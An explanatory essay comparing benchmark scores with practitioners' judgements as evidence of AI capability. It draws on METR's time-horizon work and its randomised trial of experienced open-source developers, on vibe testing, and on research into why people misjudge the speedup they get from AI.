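# Hands-on judgement and benchmark results as evidence about AI capability

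## What do practitioner reports and benchmark scores each measure?

Evidence about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do comes mainly from benchmarks and practitioner reports. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Testers run a model on the tasks and publish its score. A practitioner report is a statement about an AI tool by someone who has used it in their own work, such as a programmer, mathematician or doctor. The two often support different conclusions, and companies, governments and forecasters then have to decide how much weight to give each.

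Much of the research on this disagreement comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers, which also give it access to their models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds benchmarks and publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale.

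### How a score comes about

MirrorCode, a coding benchmark developed by Epoch AI and METR, tests whether an AI agent (a model that can use tools to run commands and edit files over many steps) can rebuild an existing program. Tom Adamczewski, its lead engineer, described the set-up on Epoch AI's podcast. The agent gets the program's documentation and a compiled copy that it can run on any input, but never the source code. It then writes its own version, which has to give exactly the same output as the original. A machine can check whether the outputs match, and the score is the number of programs in the set that the agent rebuilds successfully.

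The programs range from tiny utilities to one of roughly 100,000 lines. Before the benchmark's release, the best agents could already rebuild a text-format converter whose original has about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guessed that an engineer without AI would need several weeks to do this, though he called the estimate extremely speculative. Many of the tasks he wrote early in the project had also become too easy for agents. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, estimates that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate.

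A benchmark percentage is hard to interpret even before the benchmark saturates. On GPQA, random guessing earns 25%, and human experts scored 65%, or 74% after the test's makers discounted clear mistakes. A model that scores 50% is therefore somewhere between guessing and expertise, but as Becker (2025) pointed out in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, that does not usefully describe what the model can do. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that scores can usually put models in order, but that the size of the gap between two scores has no fixed meaning, because a small increase in score might reflect a large gain in capability or almost none.

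*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon as a more meaningful unit. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

Time horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours. Nor does it mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The exact horizons are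 also less certain than they look. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Some benchmarks use a second AI model with a detailed marking scheme, rather than a program, to score the work. For the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, people judge whether the customer would probably have accepted the AI's work. This is holistic grading, an overall verdict on whether the work is good enough to use, and it makes a benchmark quite similar to one kind of practitioner report.

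### Four kinds of practitioner report

People who say a model is "twice as good" may mean several things, and each would need different evidence to support it.

Practitioners may be giving an overall impression. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) presents figures on its researchers' use of coding agents alongside a "broader impression many of us have internally" that the agents were speeding up research. An impression can be checked once it implies a prediction, but many are too vague to imply one. If a programmer thinks model A is better than model B, a colleague can hide the names, give both models fresh tasks from the programmer's own work, and see which does better.

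Or they may be estimating their own uplift, which is how much better or faster a person works with an AI tool than without it. Working faster doesn't always mean working better, because people with AI often take on extra tasks that are quick but not worth much. In the podcast's discussion of how much AI speeds up building benchmarks, Adamczewski said that if he had to pick a number for his own work it would be 2x, and that people seem to be pretty bad at estimating this. The estimate is difficult because it compares the work with how the same work would have gone without the tool, which nobody observed. The proper check is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which tasks or people get the AI tool, so that neither enthusiasm nor an easy workload can explain the difference.

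METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a recent example of the method. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make an AI training script run faster, and were randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the older model's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because the baseline was an older AI model, this figure does not measure the uplift over working without AI. To test whether people estimate uplift accurately, a trial must also collect its participants' estimates. As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study that had measured both actual and estimated uplift for the same people and the same quantity.

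A judgement about a particular piece of output is narrower and much easier to check, because other people can examine the same output. For a November 2026 update to its time-horizon work, METR had models design new tests of AI, which its researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A second expert could grade the same designs without knowing who or what had produced them. With software, people can also check whether the project's maintainers accepted the code and whether it later broke.

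In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a writer at METR withdrew a forecast early. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that METR estimates would take people more than eight hours. With ten months of progress still to come, the writer no longer found it very plausible that agents would keep failing half of all 24-hour tasks.

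In practice, practitioners mix these kinds of judgement. Adamczewski recounted an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini had AI agents write a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a computer can run). His impression was that Carlini stopped it largely on a gut feeling that progress had stalled and that new optimisations were introducing bugs, though a spending limit may have played a part. This gut feeling combined a verdict that the code had bugs, which anyone with the code can test, with a forecast that more computing would not have helped, which went untested because the experiment ended.

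### How both can be right

In early 2025, while benchmark scores were climbing quickly, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI. To explain how both results could hold, Becker first points to reliability. Solving half of a benchmark's tasks is an achievement, but a developer who cannot tell in advance which half the model will get right has to check everything. Becker suggests that a tool might need to be right 95–99% of the time before people can accept its work without much checking, though the trial did not measure this.

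Let *t* be the time a task takes by hand, *c* the time spent instructing the AI and checking its work, and *s* the chance that the work is usable. If the developer has to start over by hand after a failure, the expected time with AI is *c* + (1 − *s*)*t*, so AI saves time only when *s* is greater than *c*/*t*. Suppose instructing and checking take 25 minutes and the AI succeeds 60% of the time. A newcomer to the project who would need 60 minutes by hand takes 49 minutes on average with AI. A maintainer who knows the code and would need 30 minutes by hand takes 37. Both can accurately report opposite effects on their speed, even though the model and its success rate are the same.

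This matters because METR's human times come from skilled people who have little or no background on the task, like a new hire or a freelance contractor. The developers in the trial had contributed to their projects for about five years on average. Becker adds that parts of a job depend on each other, so handing one part to an AI saves little if the next part requires knowing how the first was done.

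Benchmarks and practitioners also apply different standards of success. Automatic tests can establish that code does what the tests check, but a project's maintainers also want code that other people can build on. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it graded their work holistically instead of by automatic tests. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to score, which Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls a selection bias towards cut-and-dried problems and away from messy ones. The choice of tasks matters because AI models are much better at some things than others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes models that reach expert level on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple.

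A benchmark measures what a model does alone on tasks that are easy to score, whereas a practitioner sees what changes in a whole job. Benchmark results can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points to agents that wrote a browser or a compiler from very precise specifications. This would take humans weeks or months, which is longer than the tasks a naive reading of the agents' time horizons would have suggested they could do. Results also depend on the set-up. METR puts a good deal of effort into getting the best out of a model before measuring it, and the coding tool that most of the trial's developers used may not have drawn out the same abilities.

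### Four sources of evidence compared

METR surveyed 349 technical workers and also compared surveys with three other ways of finding out what AI can do. Much of the comparison is about external validity, which is how far a result holds outside the setting that produced it.

| Evidence | Strengths | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Standard tasks, easy to repeat, fairly cheap to rerun | Doubtful external validity; a narrow slice of tasks, mostly the cheaply scored ones; hard to convert into real-world quantities |
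| Randomised trials | Careful control, perhaps high external validity | Very expensive; the result can still be hard to relate to the quantity of interest |
| Usage data | Very large, relatively cheap, wide range of tasks | Selection effects; often hard to reason about |
| Surveys | Cheap and broad; easy to run inside AI companies; can reach otherwise intractable questions | People struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately |

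A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the people or tasks in the data differ from those outside it. For example, people tend to give an AI the jobs they expect it to do well, so a high success rate in usage logs partly reflects their choices. Usage data can also be accurate without measuring what we want to know. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but cautioned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much, because research has many other bottlenecks.

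Trials are the best method in theory, but METR expects that they may become more expensive as AI improves, since somebody has to do the work without it. Surveys are cheap, but their answers can be very inaccurate. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR still considers surveys worth running because their flaws differ from those of the other methods.

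### Why forecasters care

Many people who try to predict when AI will transform the economy, or take over AI research itself, extrapolate from METR's time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. If the horizon is much longer on a benchmark than in real work, their predicted dates would change.

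METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Two days before METR's update, OpenAI released data on agents working inside the company in a further instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that these agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

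A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, compared with about forty hours on the benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a task that takes three hours for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code might take a day or more for the newcomer in METR's baseline, and a workplace sample can include requests that nobody could have met. Naam compares horizons at 80% reliability and finds a bigger gap, with benchmark horizons 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. His benchmark figures are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measured directly, which adds error, but probably not enough to remove a gap of that size.

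Even the smaller gap is large for a forecast. Going from three hours to forty takes nearly four doublings, or a little over a year at the rate measured on the benchmark. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon has been growing much more slowly, which would make the delay longer.

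## How does a practitioner come to a judgement about an AI tool?

Practitioners usually form an opinion of an AI model by trying it on some of their own work, which users call vibe testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical users. Of these, 82% had vibe tested a model, and 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The sample is small and 92% of respondents used AI every day, so the results are weak evidence about the average user, but the respondents probably resemble the people who post opinions about new models. The researchers also used vibe testing to choose the two models that helped them label their data.

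### Choosing what to try

Respondents most often tried tasks from their own work, or gave two models the same prompt and compared the answers. Some kept a set of favourite test prompts, repeated a prompt to see whether the answers were stable, or left a request vague to see how the model would respond. When judging the answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the output fitted the way they work.

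Vibe testers choose both the tasks and the marking scheme, while a benchmark keeps both fixed. To see how much this matters, Itzhak and colleagues invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite standard coding problems as each user might have phrased them. Other models then compared pairs of answers from that user's point of view. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise, the models judged the answers by the user's preferences.

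For the beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 won only 3% of comparisons with the weaker GPT-OSS-20B on the original problems, but 77% on versions rewritten to show who was asking. Neutral rewording made almost no difference (6%). For the advanced developer, GPT-5.1's share fell from 91% to 58%. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers with just the solution, while the weaker model explained things like a tutor. With the rewritten prompts, GPT-5.1 did better on clarity and tone.

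The size of these swings is uncertain. Human graders agreed well with the AI judges on the original problems, but the check of the judges' grading on the rewritten problems was inconclusive. Still, two people can reach opposite verdicts on the same two models without either being wrong, because they worded their questions differently.

### How much 20 tasks can show

Informal tests also tend to be small. Suppose one model succeeds on 60% of the tasks in a user's line of work and another on 75%, and the user tries 20 tasks on each. On average the better model will succeed on 15 and the worse one on 12, but both counts vary by chance. The variance of a count of successes is *np*(1 − *p*), which is 4.8 for the worse model and 3.75 for the better one. The difference between the counts therefore averages 3, with a standard deviation of √8.55, or about 2.9.

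The expected gap is only about one standard deviation, so luck can easily hide it. The worse model comes out ahead about 12% of the time and ties about 8% of the time, so it does at least as well as the better one about one time in five. With five tasks on each model, the chance of this is 43%. Reducing the chance to one in twenty takes about 60 tasks on each.

This assumes that results on the two models are independent, as they would be if the user tried different tasks on each. Using the same tasks for both usually makes it easier to tell which model is better, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. In the extreme case, the better model can do everything the worse one can, plus another 15% of tasks. The two then tie only if none of the 20 tasks comes from that 15%, which has a probability of 0.85²⁰, or about 4%.

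People are bad at guessing how many trials they need, even when they know statistics. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein describe a 1971 study in which methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes by intuition and got them wrong. The study recommended calculating sample sizes instead.

### What the user notices

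Counting successes only works if the user can recognise a failure. Users will usually notice when a program crashes, but they can easily accept a wrong answer that is well written. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered difficult questions alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after reading its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after reading the explanation. The explanation made them more confident even though it didn't make them more accurate.

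According to the review *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in a study of 301 participants that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The problem is explanations that are merely fluent, since explanations can help when they show where the model's reasoning differs from the user's.

Professionals working in their own field can make the same mistake. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting it. About half of them worked on 18 tasks about launching a new shoe, which the researchers had picked because GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants with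 AI completed about 12% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and got quality scores more than 30% higher.

The other half had a business case of comparable difficulty. They had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 chose the wrong brand when given the instructions and all the material. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the training. The difference between the two GPT-4 groups might be due to chance.

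Both AI groups also finished sooner, by 18% and 30%. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI groups' recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong. A consultant who judged GPT-4 by how quickly the work went and how good the document looked would have rated it favourably.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI does well a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem equally hard to people can lie on either side of it. Their experiment does not show how often this misleads people at work, because it included only one task beyond the frontier, which the researchers designed to be there. It also tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The frontier has moved a long way since, but users still have to find out where it is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that high average quality is of limited use to people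 who cannot tell where a model is reliable.

### When experience becomes skill

Practice might teach people to spot where an AI tool is unreliable, depending on the feedback they get. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with impressive intuition, such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had mostly studied intuition that went wrong. They expected to disagree about when to trust a professional's intuition, but they mostly agreed.

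They describe skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants who were developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although they could not at first explain how.

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for this kind of skill. The environment has to be regular enough that some cues predict what will happen, and people need a lot of practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Feeling sure of an intuition doesn't show that it is right, because a mistaken intuition can feel just like a correct one.

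A programmer who uses AI gets some feedback of this quality. If the AI writes a function and a test fails, the programmer finds out within seconds that the request went badly. After several hundred such requests, the programmer's feeling that "it won't manage this one" may well have some predictive value.

A programmer learns much less about the tool from a hidden bug. The code passes its tests, the team adds it to the product, and the fault appears months later, when everyone may have forgotten that an AI wrote that part. Until then the programmer counts the task as a success, so late feedback slows learning and makes the tool's record look better than it is.

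Feedback is sometimes misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A user who asks a model whether its own answer is correct, and counts a "yes" as confirmation, may also be learning from misleading feedback.

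A person can meet the conditions for skilled judgement on one question but not on another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, a programmer may know whether a model can write a particular test but have little idea whether it will make the team faster over a year. Good feedback on the model's tests can make people too confident about its long-term effect on the team.

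AI tools also change much faster than most things experts learn to judge. In a review that Kahneman and Klein discuss, Shanteau found that expertise develops more readily when the thing being judged stays the same. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, then a model from a year ago could finish tasks only about a tenth as long as those today's models can finish. Some cues a user learned on the old model will no longer apply. Someone whose employer provides only a weaker model has a similar problem, since what they learn from using it may be accurate for that model but misleading about the best ones.

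Outdated low opinions of an AI tool may be especially persistent. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) confirms that people use an AI less after they have seen it make more errors. Someone who gave up on AI for a kind of task last year is therefore unlikely to notice that it now works. Outdated high opinions should be easier to correct, because people who hold them keep using the tool and can see it fail.

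### Memory and the missing comparison

A practitioner who is later asked for an opinion of an AI tool has to rely on memory, which is poor even about which work was theirs and which was the AI's. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could recall which ideas and texts they had produced with AI. When they had used AI throughout, or not at all, their confidence about where an idea came from was modestly correlated with whether they were right (about 0.23). When they had done some of the work with AI and some without, as is common in everyday work, there was almost no correlation.

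People may also misjudge how often they use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group whether they would use AI for a set of simple tasks and gave another group the same tasks with an AI chatbot available. The first group expected to use AI on 33% of tasks, but the second used it on 47%. Hardly anyone in the first group expected to need AI to add 27 and 56, but a fair number of people in the second used it for that.

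A practitioner's judgement may also depend on which episodes come to mind. Kahneman and Klein describe how people estimate the average price of a German car. Those who first consider whether it is above or below $100,000 think of Mercedes and BMWs, and guess much higher than those who start from $30,000. A memorable success or failure could plausibly bias an estimate of a tool's usefulness in the same way.

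Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, interviewed 11 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. One said that writing tests and documentation, which could once take a day, now took an hour. People repeat stories like this, but when the researchers surveyed developers across the bank, about 60% put their total time saving at less than an hour a week.

To say how much time a tool saves, people also have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, people did this quite well. They predicted that the tasks would take 99 seconds without AI, and the actual average was 94. With AI, they predicted 43 seconds, but the tasks took 86. Overall, they expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5.

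People took almost 49 seconds to write their prompts and 38 to read and use the answers, and they seem to have left much of this time out of their predictions. On the easier tasks, people with AI took 10 seconds longer than those without it.

These tasks took a minute or two, and the people making predictions had not done them. A programmer looking back on a three-day job, by contrast, knows roughly how long it took with AI but has to guess how long it would have taken without it. That guess is probably much less accurate than one about naming an Olympic medallist. METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers showed that errors persist on real work.

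### Effort and time

One possible reason people overestimate the time AI saves is that working with it feels easier. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlapping experiment that randomly assigned people to do simple tasks with or without OpenAI's GPT-4o while a hidden timer ran. The two groups took about the same time, but the group with AI rated the work 0.61 points less effortful on a seven-point scale. Pasting the instructions straight into the chat made the work feel even easier but did not make it significantly faster.

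This fits what Kahneman and Klein call attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. When asked how much time a tool saved, they may report how much easier the work felt. Yu and colleagues suggest that lower effort may explain part of the error, but their experiment did not test this directly.

The result also depends on who decides to use AI. When participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who did not. They may have used it for the tasks they found harder.

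Using AI more does not seem to correct the error, at least over a short period. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to think they would have been faster on their own. In the overlapping experiment, people who used AI often in daily life were no better at predicting how much time it would save. We would expect this from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because using a tool does not by itself show anyone how long the task would have taken without it.

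### Satisfied without saving much time

Practitioners may also like a tool for reasons that have little to do with speed. Chen and colleagues asked developers at BNY Mellon two questions about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and 2,989 responded. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, even though most reported saving less than an hour a week.

The correlation between satisfaction and reported time saved was only 0.34, so differences in one account for about 12% of the differences in the other. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied but reported saving no more than 30 minutes a week. Over 100 others reported saving more than two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

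The interviews help explain this. Developers liked being able to solve a problem without interrupting a colleague or searching the web, and some compared Copilot to working with a friend or co-worker. Some of the dissatisfaction probably also had causes other than speed. Interviewees worried that junior programmers would not learn to analyse problems themselves, and several valued the sense of owning code they had written. These are reasonable grounds for liking or disliking a tool, but they make a satisfaction score a poor substitute for a measurement of speed.

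Other studies find that people value AI tools for more than speed. Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026), in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, followed 22 developers at the software company SAP for four days and found them most satisfied with AI on monotonous, repetitive and structured tasks. The paper also cites an earlier study in which Copilot did not necessarily shorten tasks, but participants preferred having it because it gave them a good starting point.

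Practitioners' feelings about a tool can also lead them to underestimate how much it helps. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues mention an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which developers with Copilot were 55.8% faster on a programming task and underestimated their gain.

The BNY Mellon figures also have weaknesses. The developers estimated their own savings, and Copilot users could skip the questions. The survey also predates widespread use of coding agents at the bank, and agents could save much more time, so the reported hours are a poor guide to what AI saves today. The loose connection between liking a tool and reporting that it saves time is more likely to last, since many of the reasons for liking one remain.

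Plans to use a tool more do not prove its quality either. In *Developer Perceptions and Adoption in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Looi (2026) sorted 147 developers into enthusiasts, pragmatists and cautious users. The pragmatists were as keen as the enthusiasts to increase their use of AI, yet they rated its effect on code quality no higher than the cautious users did.

Looi also found that frequent users reported saving more time (a correlation of 0.46). Practice may make people better at using AI, but the people AI helps most also have more reason to use it often. A survey taken at one point in time cannot separate these explanations.

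### Passing the verdict on

A practitioner's opinion usually reaches other people without most of the evidence behind it. Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, keeping only those that named the models, described at least one concrete test and explained the judgement. Their collection is therefore probably better documented than the average post. Someone who hears only that model A beats model B does not know what the prompts were, how many there were or what counted as a good answer. The experiment with the four invented users shows that changing only the prompts can reverse the result.

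Judgements can also become firmer as they spread. Kahneman and Klein note that people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is weak and repetitive. They then state their conclusions too assertively, and others believe them more than they should. In the week after a model's release, ten reviewers may well try the same popular prompts and agree with each other. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because together they have run only one small test.

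If each of the ten had tried 20 different tasks of their own on both models, there would be 200 results for each model. With true success rates of 60% and 75%, the worse model would then match or beat the better one less than once in a thousand times. But somebody has to add up the successes and failures, which is impossible if the ten report only overall impressions, with no record of the tasks behind them.

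## How accurate are people's estimates of their own speedup?

When people think AI makes them faster, researchers can check by timing their work. A good test compares the same people's beliefs and results, and both must refer to the same quantity. If one group of programmers feels more productive and another group types more, the comparison doesn't show whether anyone was mistaken. METR's early-2025 trial of experienced open-source developers meets both conditions, and much of the debate about self-reported speedup refers to it.

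### METR's early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The 16 developers typically had more than a decade of experience, and each worked on a large project they regularly contributed to. On average, they had made 1,500 changes to their project, which had about 1.1 million lines of code and strict standards for new work. METR paid them $150 an hour.

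Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bug fixes and new features, and was meant to split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task.

Defining the tasks before the coin flip avoids a weakness of some earlier workplace experiments, which measured output by lines of code or the number of finished changes. Both can go up without more work getting done, for instance if people using AI write longer code or split it into smaller changes.

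If the coin flip placed a task in the AI-allowed group, developers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. After finishing a task, they sent the code for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported how long they had worked. They typically recorded their screens, and the researchers labelled 143 hours of video by activity.

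The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. METR also described the trial to 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the machine-learning experts predicted a 38% cut and the economists 39%.

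### How large the error was

The developers believed that AI reduced the time their tasks took by 20%, but METR measured a 19% increase. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought it took 80 minutes with AI, when it took 119. The actual time was about 1.49 times what they believed (119 / 80).

The factor is the same if we compare speeds instead of times. The developers thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were only 0.84 times as fast.

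| Who estimated | Estimated change in time | Estimated time ratio | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | 0.76 | 1.57 |
| Developers, after the tasks | −20% | 0.80 | 1.49 |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 0.62 | 1.92 |
| Economists | −39% | 0.61 | 1.95 |

The measured slowdown is uncertain, so the error factor is too. The factor for the developers' later estimate is 1.28 if the true slowdown was 2% and 1.74 if it was 39%, so they overestimated the benefit of AI in either case.

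If the speedups people usually claim from AI tools were overstated by the same factor, someone who reports being twice as fast would really be about 1.34 times as fast, and someone who reports being 1.4 times as fast would be slightly slower than without AI.

However, we have no good reason to think the factor of 1.49 is constant. It comes from one small group of developers, who were working on code they knew very well with tools that are long out of date. People may also find a large effect easier to judge than a small one. It is therefore better to treat 1.49 as an example of how wrong experienced people can be than to divide every claimed speedup by it.

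### Why the work took longer

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and could not tell whether the other nine contributed. Much of this evidence comes from splitting an already small set of tasks into smaller groups, and the researchers call it speculative.

One likely cause is that the developers knew their projects so well. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had most experience with, and they noticed this. A developer new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when, for example, someone saves a change) said the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said AI had no chance of doing better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

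The size of the projects probably mattered too, since developers reported that the AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code. The models also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, a developer might know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it.

The AI's suggestions were often not good enough to use. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of them, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and solving it by hand. In the labelled recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up. Instead, they spent time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and they were idle somewhat more.

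The last likely cause of the slowdown is that developers misjudged AI's effect and kept using it because they thought it was helping. Nobody had to use AI, so if they had realised that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, which would have brought the slowdown close to zero.

The developers may also have preferred working with AI even if it was slower. Some said it took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues could not establish whether this preference contributed to the slowdown, but it fits the experiments by Yu and colleagues in which AI made tasks feel easier without making them faster.

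One participant later described how he used to lose time with AI. While a prompt was running, he would look at social media and stay there long after the AI had finished, though he was more careful during the trial. He had also lost time repeatedly correcting the same small breaches of his project's coding style. He could believe that AI had slowed him down in early 2025, but found this much harder to believe of the models released over the following months.

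METR's range for the effect of AI on one developer's work went from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, which is too few to say much about any one of them. The same caution applies to Quentin Anthony, who had the best result of the 16 developers, a 38% speedup. He thought that others had got distracted while waiting for the AI, or had kept prompting it in the hope that it would suddenly solve the whole problem. Both explanations are plausible, but he may also have been lucky with his tasks.

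### Objections to the trial

Many people responded that the trial's 16 developers were too few. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in skill between them should not bias the result much. The small number is a bigger problem for generalising, because 16 maintainers of large open-source projects may not resemble other programmers.

Another possible weakness is that the developers timed themselves. Their reports of hours worked are more trustworthy than their estimates of speedup, though, because only the estimates involve guessing about work that never happened. The researchers could also check the reported times against the screen recordings, and Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown with other outcome measures.

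Critics also pointed out that hourly pay gives people little reason to hurry, and that it is easy to relax while an AI is working. METR replied that paying per task could have led developers to split up their tasks or lower their standards. The developers earned the same rate with and without AI, so hourly pay would distort the comparison only if it slowed them down more in one case than in the other.

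Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, made the objection that received the most attention. He argued that the trial mostly measured people who were still getting used to Cursor. By his count, only one of the 16 developers had used it for more than a week, and that developer was about 20% faster with AI.

METR answered that 14 of the developers had already spent at least ten hours with language models, and seven of them had spent hundreds. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The outside experts knew many of the developers were new to Cursor and still predicted a large speedup.

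Shear and METR disagree about whether working in Cursor is a separate skill or mostly the same as using ChatGPT while programming. The trial is evidence against quick gains from practice, but it can't settle the disagreement because only one developer had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, which is very little evidence about what happens after that point.

METR largely agrees with its critics that the setting was unusual. Becker and colleagues say that the results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better AI could speed up even these developers. Other experiments have found gains. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which developers at three companies who were randomly assigned Copilot completed 26% more tasks. That experiment counted tasks by measures such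 as the number of code changes, the kind of measure METR wanted to avoid.

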